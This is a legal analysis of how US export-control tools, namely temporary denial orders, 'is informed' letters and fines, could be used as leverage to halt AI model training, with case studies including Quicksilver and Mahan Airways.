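# Temporary denial orders and export penalties as leverage over US AI companies

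## Export privileges and the agency that can take them away

Under US law, a company's export privileges are its freedom to take part in transactions covered by the country's rules on civilian and dual-use exports. Dual-use items have both civilian uses and military, terrorist or weapons-related ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, runs and enforces the rules and can take the privileges away with a denial order. If BIS expects a violation soon, it can issue a temporary denial order without a hearing, for up to 180 days, and renew it. It can also fine the company.

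A large American AI company typically has customers and computing power abroad and foreign engineers at home, so it has a lot to lose under an order denying its export privileges. BIS has no general power to forbid training inside the United States, but an official who wanted to stop the company from training new models might use such an order in the hope that the company would stop training rather than continue without its foreign business.

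### The statute and the regulations

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* section, the President controls the movement of items out of the country and onward between foreign countries. The President also controls work by Americans, wherever they are, relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants for chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences, revokes them, and imposes temporary denial orders.

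BIS's detailed rules under that statute are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Most of the important terms below come from the EAR.

Congress also set out the purpose of these powers in a policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter. It allows export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary to restrict exports that would build up another country's military potential to the detriment of American security, or to further foreign policy. Another provision directs the President to maintain American leadership in science and technology. Congress did not write these provisions with a halt to AI training in mind, and an official who used export powers to idle a leading American laboratory would have to justify that action under them, particularly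 the one on scientific and technological leadership.

An Under Secretary heads BIS, supported by an assistant secretary for export administration and another for export enforcement. The assistant secretary for export enforcement signs temporary denial orders. The enforcement staff is small for its workload. BIS (2025) reported in its fiscal year 2026 budget request that its agents average 26 cases and another 19 leads each, far more than agents at comparable agencies.

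### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "export" to mean more than shipping goods abroad. The definitions in *Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sets the regulations' scope, are easiest to follow using a single AI chip as an example.

A company that ships the chip from Texas to a data centre in Norway has exported it. If the Norwegian operator later sends the chip to Sweden, that is a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the operator instead sells it to a second Norwegian firm, BIS calls this an in-country transfer, which is a change of end user or end use within the same country.

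Under US export rules, a "transmission out of the United States" is an export, so a company exports model weights when it copies them from a server in California to one in Norway. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. The rules make an exception for unclassified technology and software that stays encrypted from end to end, meets certain security standards, and is not deliberately stored in a country under a US arms embargo. That exception suits an encrypted backup better than a working copy, because the foreign server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model.

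The least intuitive case is the deemed export. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco, a Canadian citizen on a work visa, reads a company's unpublished training code on a colleague's screen. BIS treats that as an export to Canada, though neither the code nor the engineer has left the building. A conversation about the code would also count. The rule covers technology and source code (the form programmers write and read) but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so someone born in China who later became Canadian counts as Canadian.

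For this purpose, the U.S. Code's definition of "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents and certain protected individuals, so a green-card holder in the same office can read the same source code without an export taking place.

It is much less clear whether a customer abroad who only uses a model receives an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers and the customer sends a question and gets text back. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign use of American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend them to foreign remote access to controlled US technology. AI companies make most of their foreign sales through remote use, so if it is not an export, a denial order might leave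 much of that revenue unaffected.

### Items that need no licence

BIS has jurisdiction over any "item" (a commodity, software or technology) that is "subject to the EAR". According to BIS, this includes all items in the United States, all US-origin items wherever they are, and some foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content or are produced from specified American technology. The chips in a Virginia data centre are therefore subject to the EAR even if no one plans to export them.

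Published information and software are not subject to the EAR, and neither are the results of fundamental research. Posting a model's weights openly on the internet generally removes them from the EAR, while keeping them secret does not. Other agencies control the export of some items instead. The State Department, for example, controls the export of weapons on the US Munitions List.

A transaction that is subject to the EAR falls within the regulations' jurisdiction but does not necessarily need a licence. Under BIS's *Part 736*, which sets out ten general prohibitions, people may carry out such transactions without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. BIS says that only a relatively small percentage of exports and reexports need a licence application. Many ordinary goods are not on any control list, and BIS gives them the catch-all label EAR99.

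The most advanced AI chips are on the control list, but whether exporting them requires a licence also depends on where they are going. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, lists the destinations that require one: three existing groups of countries, which include China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Norway is not among them, so an ordinary sale to a Norwegian company needs no licence on account of its destination, though it may need one if the buyer's data centre supplies a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies.

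The Biden administration put some model weights on the control list in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, and formally did so eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rescission also ended the special licence requirement for weights. If Rozenshtein is right that unpublished weights are the clearest example of controlled "technology" that an AI company has, those held in the United States are still within BIS's jurisdiction.

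A denial order applies to a person, whereas a licence requirement applies to a transaction, so a company under a denial order cannot lawfully sell chips to Norway even if the same sale needed no licence the day before. The standard order in BIS's *Part 764* bars the denied person from taking part, "directly or indirectly", in any transaction involving goods, software or technology within BIS's jurisdiction that have left the United States or are due to leave it. The order makes no exception for harmless goods or friendly countries. Licence exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying for a licence, do not apply to conduct that a denial order forbids. The company would need a specific authorisation from BIS, which BIS grants "on an exceptional basis".

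Much of what an AI company sends abroad may need no licence. A denial order still covers all of it at once, which is why the order carries weight against a software company. Tightening the licensing rules item by item would be slow and would miss some exports.

### Licence requirements, the Entity List, denial orders and fines

These four differ in whom BIS can use them against and what it has to establish first, though news reports often call them all "export controls" or "blacklisting".

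| Tool | Who can be the target | Effect | What BIS needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement | Any exporter, or one company by letter | The exporter must get permission for certain exports | A published rule or an individual notice; no violation |
| Entity List | Foreign parties only | Suppliers need a licence to send the listed party specified items | Reasonable cause to believe the party threatens US security or foreign policy interests |
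| Denial order | Any person, including a US company | The denied person loses some or all export privileges, and others may not help it export | A violation, certain criminal convictions, or (for a temporary order) an imminent violation |
| Fine | Any violator | The violator pays money | A violation, with notice and an opportunity for a hearing |

A licence requirement usually comes from a general rule, but BIS can also impose one on a single company overnight by sending an "is informed" letter, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Rozenshtein thinks BIS probably used such a letter for the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two of its Claude models. The letter is narrower than a denial order because it restricts only the exports it describes.

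The Entity List is the best known of the four because large Chinese technology firms are on it, but it can't be used against an American company. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) says that the list does not include US persons, and the statute likewise refers to a list of "foreign persons". A committee with members from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy approves changes to the Entity List, whereas a temporary denial order needs the signature of one Commerce official.

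BIS can punish a company with either a denial order or a fine. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section, export bans and fines are both civil penalties, which the Secretary may impose only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. BIS puts the temporary order in a separate class, "protective administrative measures". Its stated purpose is to prevent an imminent violation, so eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the text of the rule, lets BIS seek the order *ex parte*, meaning without the company present. This legal distinction lets BIS act quickly, though it may seem academic to a company in the middle of a training run. It also ties the order to a future export violation rather than to anything else an official may dislike about the company.

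BIS's *Penalties* page gives the maximum fine since January 2025 as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip shipment, the second figure would be higher.

### Pressure and prohibition

Training a model in the United States is not an export. If a company trains a model on chips in Texas, the resulting weights are also in Texas, so nothing has left the country. BIS states expressly that moving items between American states is not an export, and neither is passing technology or software to someone in the United States who is not a foreign person. However, foreign engineers on the team may receive deemed exports as they work. A company could in principle reassign them and continue training.

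The one part of ECRA that might offer a direct power over AI companies regulates certain conduct by Americans even when nothing is exported. The U.S. Code lets the Secretary notify a person individually that an activity needs a licence if it may support the design or development of, among other things, chemical or biological weapons. An official could argue that training a model with dangerous knowledge of biology is "support" of that kind, but this looks like a stretch. The President's underlying authority is over activities relating to "specific" weapons and programmes, and training a general-purpose model in Texas is only distantly related to any of them.

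The day after a denial order, the company could not legally ship a chip to Norway. Doing so wilfully would be a crime, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. But the company could legally go on training in Texas with its American staff and the chips it already has. A prohibition on training would make the training run itself an offence. Under a denial order, the government can only make the company poorer until it agrees to stop, and the company can decide that the model is worth more than its foreign business. Whether the pressure would work therefore depends partly on money and only partly on the law.

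Critics of the AI industry and at least one industry leader want some way to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. Deployment means release to users, so Amodei's proposal does not cover training. People who would go further point out that a model can do harm before its release, because the company's own staff use it and thieves can copy the weights. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would give the government powers over dangerous models, but none has passed, which is why anyone would consider using an export power instead.

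The objection is to who would hold such a power and on what terms. In the same essay, Amodei asked for protections "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein regards the June order as an example of what happens without them, because the export letter had no standards behind it, rested on disputed technical facts and followed months of hostility between the company and the administration. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set up a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process.

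A denial order used to stop training would be open to the same complaint, and perhaps a worse one. BIS has rules about when an export violation is imminent but none about when a training run is too dangerous to continue, so the official making the demand would have no published test to meet and the company could not cite one in reply.

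## Which violations an AI company could be charged with

A denial order is normally based on a past or expected export violation. BIS lists the possible violations in Part 764. The broadest covers any conduct forbidden by the export statute, the regulations, or an order or licence issued under them. BIS can also charge anyone who helps with a violation, attempts one or conspires to commit one. Other violations include evasion, false statements, failure to file reports or keep records, and dealing in an item while knowing that someone has violated export rules involving it.

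Most of this has little to do with training models on chips in Texas and selling access to them. Five possibilities are worth considering.

| Possible violation | What BIS would have to show | Fit for a company that trains and serves models |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed chips sent to overseas data centres | The company exported chips that needed a licence, or helped someone else do so | Fair if it ships its own chips, poor if it rents |
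| Controlled technology released to foreign staff | An employee received technology or source code that needed a licence for that person's country | Poor before an "is informed" letter, good after one |
| Weights sent abroad | The company copied weights to a foreign server without a licence it needed | Poor before a letter, good after one |
| False statements to BIS | The company misled officials, or hid a material fact, in an export matter | Poor until BIS starts asking questions |
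| Using items tied to someone else's violation | The company used an item while knowing of the violation | Poor, unless an overseas supplier is breaking the rules |

### Chips in overseas data centres

Advanced AI chips are the clearest case, because they are on the control list and an AI company may own thousands of them. A company commits a violation if it sends one without a licence to China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Norway. BIS has required a licence for sending chips to such subsidiaries since November 2023 and confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it still does, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

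BIS added two more licence requirements in its interim final rule on remote access, which took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026. BIS invited comments only afterwards.

Under the first new requirement, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

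The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", as Morrison Foerster explain. This is roughly a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers above the threshold a year after buying its chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

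Under the rule, the restrictions depend on where a data centre's customers have their headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. Some press coverage got this wrong, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips* (Johnson, 2026), which described the restrictions as covering data centres in the embargoed countries.

The second new requirement covers advanced chips going to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, including Malaysia. BIS excludes chips going to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the exporter files certain reports.

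Suppose an American AI company rents 50,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre. Its own use doesn't count towards the Chinese-customer threshold. Morrison Foerster read the exclusion from the destination requirement as covering American end users as well as American consignees, so whether the requirement applies could depend on whether BIS treats the AI company or the Malaysian operator as the end user. If a licence is required, the party that exports or transfers the chips needs it. Merely renting the chips would not make the AI company the exporter, but the company could lose its capacity if BIS refused the licence.

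An American company that ships its own chips to Malaysia is more exposed, because it has to file the reports. Gayed (2026) says in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that the monthly reporting cycle began in December 2026. Failing to file a required report is itself a violation. But BIS treats inadvertent record-keeping lapses and immaterial filing errors as "minor or technical", and a late report would be weak grounds for cutting off all of a company's exports.

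The rule would apply more directly to an American company that ran a data centre abroad and rented it to Chinese companies. It is less clear whether selling them answers from a model counts as providing computing power. BIS wrote the requirement to cover "direct or indirect access", and listed both training and running advanced models among its concerns. Either way, a company with few Chinese-owned customers would probably stay below the threshold.

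Suspicion over chips has so far fallen mostly on sellers and intermediaries. American policymakers are scrutinising the Chinese company Megaspeed, which reportedly made $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia. Johnson writes that some of those chips may have gone to China, in an account that involves no American AI developer.

BIS also made claims in the November rule about the legal status of earlier data centre deals in which Chinese companies had remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable". If BIS's view prevailed, some deals that companies had thought lawful might be unlawful.

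### Weights and foreign staff

Copying model weights to a data centre in Norway is an export, and for a while it looked as if this would often need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. Copying a covered model to a foreign server without a licence could have been a clear violation of that rule.

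BIS ended that control with its November 2026 rule, which removed 4E091, the control-list entry for weights. According to Gayed, the rule also deleted the definition of "model weights" and an extension of the control to some weights produced abroad. Copying weights to Norway therefore no longer needs a licence under 4E091.

The weights control was still on the books between May 2025, when BIS announced that it would drop the rule, and the formal rescission, so an official could argue that it applied to copies companies made in that period. That argument looks weak, because BIS had told its own enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that BIS made an exception for chips going to Chinese-owned companies, which still needed licences, on the ground that this requirement was older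 than the 2025 rule. That reasoning does not extend to the weights control, which had no older version.

An official would have the same difficulty bringing a charge over foreign staff. Showing unpublished training code to a Canadian engineer is a deemed export, but it breaks the law only if that code needs a licence for Canada. Most of what such an engineer sees at an AI company probably doesn't need one.

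The regulations do control some equipment and software for cyberattacks, and Rozenshtein notes that "technology" includes the information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A company that builds hacking tests for its models might hold some of that information, and sharing it with some foreign testers could be a violation. The company could prevent another violation by changing who works on those tests, so the violation would be a narrow basis for an order against the whole business.

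### How an "is informed" letter creates a violation

BIS can change this immediately by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without a public rule or comment period. Suppose the Canadian engineer works with the weights of an unreleased model in San Francisco on Monday, when no licence is required. On Tuesday BIS sends the company a letter stating that it needs a licence to release those weights to any foreign person. If the engineer opens the same files on Wednesday, the company has released technology without the required licence, which is a violation of the first and broadest kind on BIS's list.

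BIS would not have to prove that the company knew of or intended a violation of the general prohibition, though a criminal charge would require wilfulness.

Rozenshtein notes that BIS earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letter Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, is probably a more recent example. The company complied within hours.

A company can avoid the violation by stopping every release that the letter covers, applying for a licence and waiting for a decision. The letter only creates the requirement, so there is no violation to charge until someone at the company breaks it.

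A broader letter is harder to obey. A company might have one evening to remove its foreign engineers' access to shared code and files, and missing a single account would be enough for a violation. Anthropic withdrew its models from everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Rozenshtein adds that a control on weights might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

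An official could therefore write a letter that almost any large AI company would violate by accident. But a temporary denial order requires evidence that the company is about to commit another violation, and one that looked accidental would be poor evidence of that. The official would have a much stronger case against a company that openly refused to comply with the letter.

It is also unclear what such a letter can cover. Commerce had not published the legal basis for the June letter when Rozenshtein wrote, three days after it arrived. A letter about the weights themselves has the strongest legal basis, since weights are an actual item of technology. The basis for a letter that forbids all foreign use of a model depends on whether use from abroad is an export, which is disputed.

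### Whether remote use of a model is an export

For years BIS generally did not treat remote use as an export. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar position on software. BIS has not regarded a foreign customer's use of a program hosted on an American server as an export, so long as the customer cannot download the program and receives no code, licence key or controlled technology.

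An AI model that customers use over the internet fits this description well, because the weights never leave the American server. By that reasoning, an AI company could serve customers worldwide without exporting its model.

The best argument on the other side comes from the condition about controlled technology. If a model gives a foreign user the information necessary to develop a controlled cyberweapon, the user may have received controlled technology, even though the model has not moved. Rozenshtein thinks the definition of technology "arguably" covers such outputs. But the regulations exclude published information, so an answer that only repeats what is already on the internet would not count as controlled technology.

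This argument works for particular answers, but it doesn't make every conversation with a foreigner an export. Help with a wedding speech, for example, is hard to describe as a transfer of cyberweapon technology. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to treat the ban as a precaution, needed because the company's safeguards can't reliably stop the dangerous answers. Whether they can is a factual question, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about it in June.

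AI that writes software is a harder case. BIS took its position with ordinary hosted programs in mind, where the customer uses the program but never receives its code. A coding model sends its customers new code. That code is separate from the model's own, but it is still software, and sending it abroad looks more like an export than answering a question does. Most of it would presumably be ordinary software that needs no licence, so the company would not commit a violation by sending it.

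The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, would settle part of the dispute. The House passed it, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. The bill had evidently not taken effect by 19 November 2026, since Wiley Rein wrote that day that export controls had not barred remote access to computing power before that day's rule.

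If enacted, the bill would cover only "controlled" technology. BIS has just taken model weights off the control list, so it would have to put them back, or send a letter, before the law could have much effect on a company that serves models.

Under the November rule, BIS regulates the sale and transfer of the chips and makes a licence depend on who will use them remotely. The rule does not declare remote use to be an export either. Wiley Rein thinks it "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it. An official who wanted to charge a company for serving foreign customers from a data centre in Virginia would still have to overcome BIS's own statements from 2009 and 2014.

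### False statements and other people's violations

The remaining two candidates do not depend on whether the company's own exports needed a licence.

A company breaks the rules if it makes a false or misleading statement, or conceals a material fact, in an export investigation, in export paperwork or in order to carry out an export. The statement may be made to BIS or any other US agency, either directly or through someone else, such as a shipping agent. Misleading officials about a model's safety would not be a violation unless the company did so in an export matter.

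BIS also treats earlier statements as still in force. If the facts change, the company has to tell BIS in writing as soon as it learns of the change. A company that described its foreign staff's access to weights in March and changed that access in June could commit a violation by not telling BIS. An investigation is therefore risky even for a company that has exported nothing illegally, because a long series of answers about complicated computer systems may well contain a mistake, and the provision on false statements, unlike the one on evasion, doesn't mention intent.

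The provision on other people's violations forbids a person to buy, store, use, sell or finance an item, among other things, while knowing that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. BIS applied this idea to AI chips in May 2025, when it warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could lead to penalties and a loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. American AI companies have little reason to use those chips.

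An AI company could more realistically be charged because of an overseas landlord's conduct. If a Malaysian data centre were illegally supplying Chinese companies with the same chips its American tenant was using, and the tenant knew, BIS could argue that the tenant was using items tied to a violation. BIS would have to prove that the tenant knew, and a tenant that learned of the problem could move out.

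An aggressive reading of the provision would also cover training inside the United States. Everything in the country is subject to the export regulations, including a company's training code. If a company releases that code to a foreign engineer without a required licence, later learns of the violation, and keeps using the code to train models, the provision, read literally, forbids that use. This would be a remarkable result, since an unlicensed release to one engineer could make a whole training programme unlawful.

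BIS would be stretching a rule that seems meant for people who deal in illegally traded goods. Its recent guidance also suggests a narrower reading. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, when BIS confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies in May 2026, it assured bona fide data centre operators who otherwise follow the rules that they need not stop using or servicing their chips. An official could threaten to use the aggressive reading but should not rely on it.

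### A company with a clean record

If a company has no known violations, an official could start by searching BIS's own files. Companies often have a reason to report their mistakes, because BIS gives credit for voluntary disclosure and treats deliberately hiding a significant violation as an aggravating factor. To get the credit, a company must come forward before the government has learned of the problem from someone else and opened an inquiry. A company that has never been penalised may therefore already have told BIS about a shipment or release it made without a required licence.

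If the files are empty, the official could ask about overseas chips, for example, or about which company files foreign employees can open. The answers might reveal a violation, and a false answer would itself be a violation. But questioning takes time, and BIS's agents already have heavy caseloads.

Putting weights back on the control list would be more ambitious. BIS can do this quickly; Johnson reports that Commerce used its ECRA powers to skip the usual notice and comment for the November rule. But a new listing would apply to every company with a covered model, so it is a clumsy way to put pressure on one of them. It would also reverse a decision that BIS made formal only in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing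 the November rule, so the official might also need support from outside the department.

That leaves the "is informed" letter as the quickest option. If the company defies it, the official has a violation to cite and probably a good argument that more will follow. If the company obeys in full and answers every question truthfully, the official has no grounds for a denial order. The company would still lose whatever foreign business or staff access the letter covered, but it could keep training models with the rest of its staff.

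## How a temporary denial order is issued, renewed and appealed

Suppose the company defies the letter, and a week later its Canadian engineer is still working on the restricted weights with management's approval. BIS can then seek a temporary denial order under section 766.24 of the EAR.

### The request and the order

BIS's investigators, the Office of Export Enforcement, take their evidence to the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who decides whether to sign the order. No judge reviews the evidence first. BIS does not have to warn the company, since a warning would give the company time to finish the exports that worried BIS, so the company receives notice only once the order is in force.

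According to the eCFR, BIS must show that an order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation of the export statute, the regulations, or an earlier order or licence. The Assistant Secretary may deny some or all of the company's export privileges, so an order can be narrower than the standard one.

The order has to define the imminent violation and explain why there was no hearing. BIS publishes every denial order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but it can word the explanation to protect national security, business secrets and its own investigation. In the Quicksilver case, described below, the explanation was one sentence, little more than a statement that BIS had shown an imminent violation.

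The violation named in an order against the AI company would be the foreign engineers' access to the weights. It could not be the training run, because training in the United States is not a violation.

If necessary to prevent evasion, BIS can extend the order to "related persons", meaning people or companies connected to the target by ownership, control or business ties. An AI company's foreign subsidiaries would be obvious candidates. A related person can appeal but has no right to oppose the order or its renewal.

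### Two senses of "imminent"

A violation is imminent in time if it is about to happen. Emails showing that the company will copy the restricted weights to a server in Norway on Friday would be good evidence of this.

A violation can also be imminent because it is likely, in which case BIS does not have to show when it will happen. BIS can argue from the company's past conduct that it will probably commit another violation. The regulation contrasts violations that are "significant, deliberate, covert and/or likely to occur again" with those that are "technical or negligent". Forgetting to close one engineer's account would be negligent, but if managers told the engineer to carry on and deleted the access logs, the violation would be deliberate and covert. Because of the "and/or", BIS does not need to show all four qualities, so a company that publicly refused to obey the letter could still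 face an order even though it hid nothing.

A company might also keep releasing the weights because its lawyers think the letter is invalid. It would call this a legal dispute, but BIS would probably get its order, because section 766.24 has no exception for good-faith disagreement and the company would have told BIS what it planned to do next.

To show that a violation is likely, BIS may also argue that other companies need a public warning to stop dealing with the target in American items. This argument makes most sense for an obscure firm whose customers don't know where their designs are going. It is weaker for a famous AI company, though the warning would certainly reach the firms that supply its overseas data centres.

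### Renewal

If the Assistant Secretary signed a 180-day order on 1 March 2027, the calendar would look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 8 August | Last day for BIS to request renewal (20 days before expiry) |
| 21 August | Last day for the company to file its opposition (seven days before) |
| 23 August | Last day for a late opposition, if the company shows good cause (five days before) |
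| 28 August | The order expires unless the Assistant Secretary renews it |

Both of the main filing deadlines fall on a weekend, so each side would be wise to file by the Friday before its deadline. If BIS files on the last day allowed, the company has 13 days to answer.

The Assistant Secretary who signed the order also decides whether to renew it. The company is entitled to a hearing if it requests one in its written opposition, but the hearing is ordinarily limited to oral argument. The company usually can't demand BIS's documents, although the Assistant Secretary may allow a limited request for good cause. If the company files nothing, the Assistant Secretary can renew the order without a hearing.

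An ordinary renewal extends the order by up to 180 days, which would take this one to 24 February 2028. Since August 2023, BIS has also been able to request a renewal of up to a year. The Federal Register's *Revisions of Temporary Denial Order Provisions To Allow for Extended Renewals* (2023) explains that BIS must support such a request with specific facts showing a pattern of apparent violations since the order was issued. A prediction of violations can justify a 180-day renewal but not a longer one. BIS had in mind foreign airlines such as Russia's Aeroflot, which it had put under an order in April 2022 and accused of continuing to fly aircraft subject to the EAR. If the evidence doesn't show a pattern, the Assistant Secretary can still grant 180 days.

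BIS can renew a temporary denial order any number of times. It first issued one against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, on 17 March 2008. According to the Federal Register's *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2023), the Assistant Secretary granted an extended renewal in October 2023 because of the airline's "repeated, ongoing and/or continuous" apparent violations. A later notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*, lists renewals going back to September 2008. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Минторг США продлил экспортные ограничения в отношении Mahan Airway* (2026) that the Commerce Department had extended the restrictions for another year in October 2026, more than 18 years after the first order.

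However, Mahan is a poor model for an order against an American company. BIS has been able to keep renewing the order because the airline appears to keep breaking the rules from a country where American officials can't arrest anyone. Executives in the United States who did the same would risk prison.

### The appeal

The company can appeal against the first order or a renewal at any time. The appeal goes to an administrative law judge through the Coast Guard's docketing centre in Baltimore. The company can argue only that the evidence does not support the finding that the order is necessary to prevent an imminent violation. The order stays in force during the appeal.

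The rules set short deadlines for an appeal. If the company appealed on Monday 8 March 2027 and BIS received its papers that day, BIS would have until 15 March to reply. The judge would have 10 working days, until 22 March, to recommend that the order be affirmed, modified or vacated, normally without a hearing. The Under Secretary would have five working days after receiving the recommendation to decide, so the company could expect a final decision by about 29 March.

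The judge is the first person outside BIS to weigh the evidence but can only make a recommendation. The Under Secretary may reject the recommendation, and can uphold the order if there is "reason to believe" it is required, an undemanding test. After that, the company would have to go to federal court.

A recent appeal took much longer. In August 2022, BIS issued a temporary order against Hans De Geetere and a company of his in Belgium, alleging that they had acquired or tried to acquire American items under false pretences for prohibited users or uses. The order expired in February 2023 without being renewed. De Geetere appealed three years later, citing new evidence from the Belgian government.

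According to the final decision, published in the Federal Register as *In the Matter of*, the Coast Guard's docketing centre received the appeal on 12 February 2026. On the normal timetable, the judge's recommendation was due by 27 February, but it came on 14 May. Funding had lapsed for the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, and the centre could not process the appeal until funding resumed on 30 April. The Under Secretary dismissed the appeal on 26 May, 103 days after the centre received it.

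The order had expired in 2023, so nobody had much reason to hurry, and the judge and the Under Secretary both met their deadlines once the case reached the judge. But the same funding lapse would presumably have delayed an appeal against an order in force, and 103 days is more than half the term of a 180-day order. A company losing foreign customers every week could suffer most of the damage before anyone ruled on its appeal.

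De Geetere lost because there was no longer an order to affirm, modify or vacate. The judge added that, even if BIS had been wrong to issue the order, an appeal could not force the agency to hand over documents, pay costs or publish a correction. If an order against an AI company expired during an appeal, the company might therefore never find out whether the order had been justified.

### Quicksilver, Rapid Cut and US Prototype

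On 7 June 2022 BIS issued a temporary denial order against Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and US Prototype, three American companies that shared officers and a rented mailbox in Wilmington, North Carolina. Customers sent Quicksilver and Rapid Cut technical drawings of parts they wanted made, and the drawings went to China for 3D printing without the required licences. Copying AI model weights abroad is fairly similar, since in both cases the export is a computer file.

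The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its evidence in its *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges*. In July 2017 an American customer sent Quicksilver about a dozen drawings and design files for parts of a prototype satellite. Quicksilver had just signed an agreement to follow US export law, and the purchase orders repeated the requirement. The parts arrived the next month with a shipping label that listed an address in China for Quicksilver. The customer's parent company alerted BIS around February 2020.

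BIS found two similar cases. In 2020 Quicksilver received drawings from a defence contractor, some of them marked as export-controlled. Drawings for parts of submersible vessels, which were on the State Department's munitions list, went to China. In May 2021 Rapid Cut received drawings of ground equipment for a rocket, with an export warning on every page, and these also went to China.

The rocket drawings left the country about 13 months before the order, and BIS did not describe any later export or say that another was about to happen. The Assistant Secretary still found a violation "imminent in degree of likelihood", relying on the companies' "clear disregard" for export law and the risk to national security. Customers had warned the companies repeatedly, which made it hard to attribute the exports to ignorance.

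The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the order in *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022). The law firm Mayer Brown's note *BIS Takes Enforcement Action Against US Companies Under Investigation* (2022) quotes BIS as ranking such orders among its most significant civil sanctions. That is an odd description, since the regulations treat the orders as protection and not as punishment, but the three companies probably saw the order as a sanction.

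The Assistant Secretary renewed the order on 5 December 2022. By then, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Renewing Temporary Denial of Export Privileges*, investigators had found more American customers whose drawings had gone to China, including drawings of firearm components, and numerous other suspected violations between 2017 and 2022. They also had evidence that someone in China with a Rapid Cut email address had told customers they could get round the denial order by cancelling their Rapid Cut orders and placing them with a Chinese company. The three companies replied that this person worked for the Chinese company, which was a separate business that paid Rapid Cut commissions.

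The second renewal, on 1 June 2023, was milder. The companies had taken steps to improve their compliance, and the Assistant Secretary accepted that they had made a significant effort to give BIS a detailed account of past violations. BIS still wanted the order renewed, because it had received new evidence as recently as April and did not yet know the full extent of the misconduct. But it asked to exclude EAR99 items, which are not on the control list. The Assistant Secretary agreed, and the new order in the Federal Register (2023) covered only listed items. The finding also softened, from "a likelihood of imminent violations" in December to "there remains a concern" about them in June.

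That renewal ran until 28 November 2023. There is no public sign of a further renewal, a charge or a settlement. The companies therefore seem to have spent almost 18 months under temporary orders without BIS having to prove its case in a full penalty proceeding.

### Large technology companies

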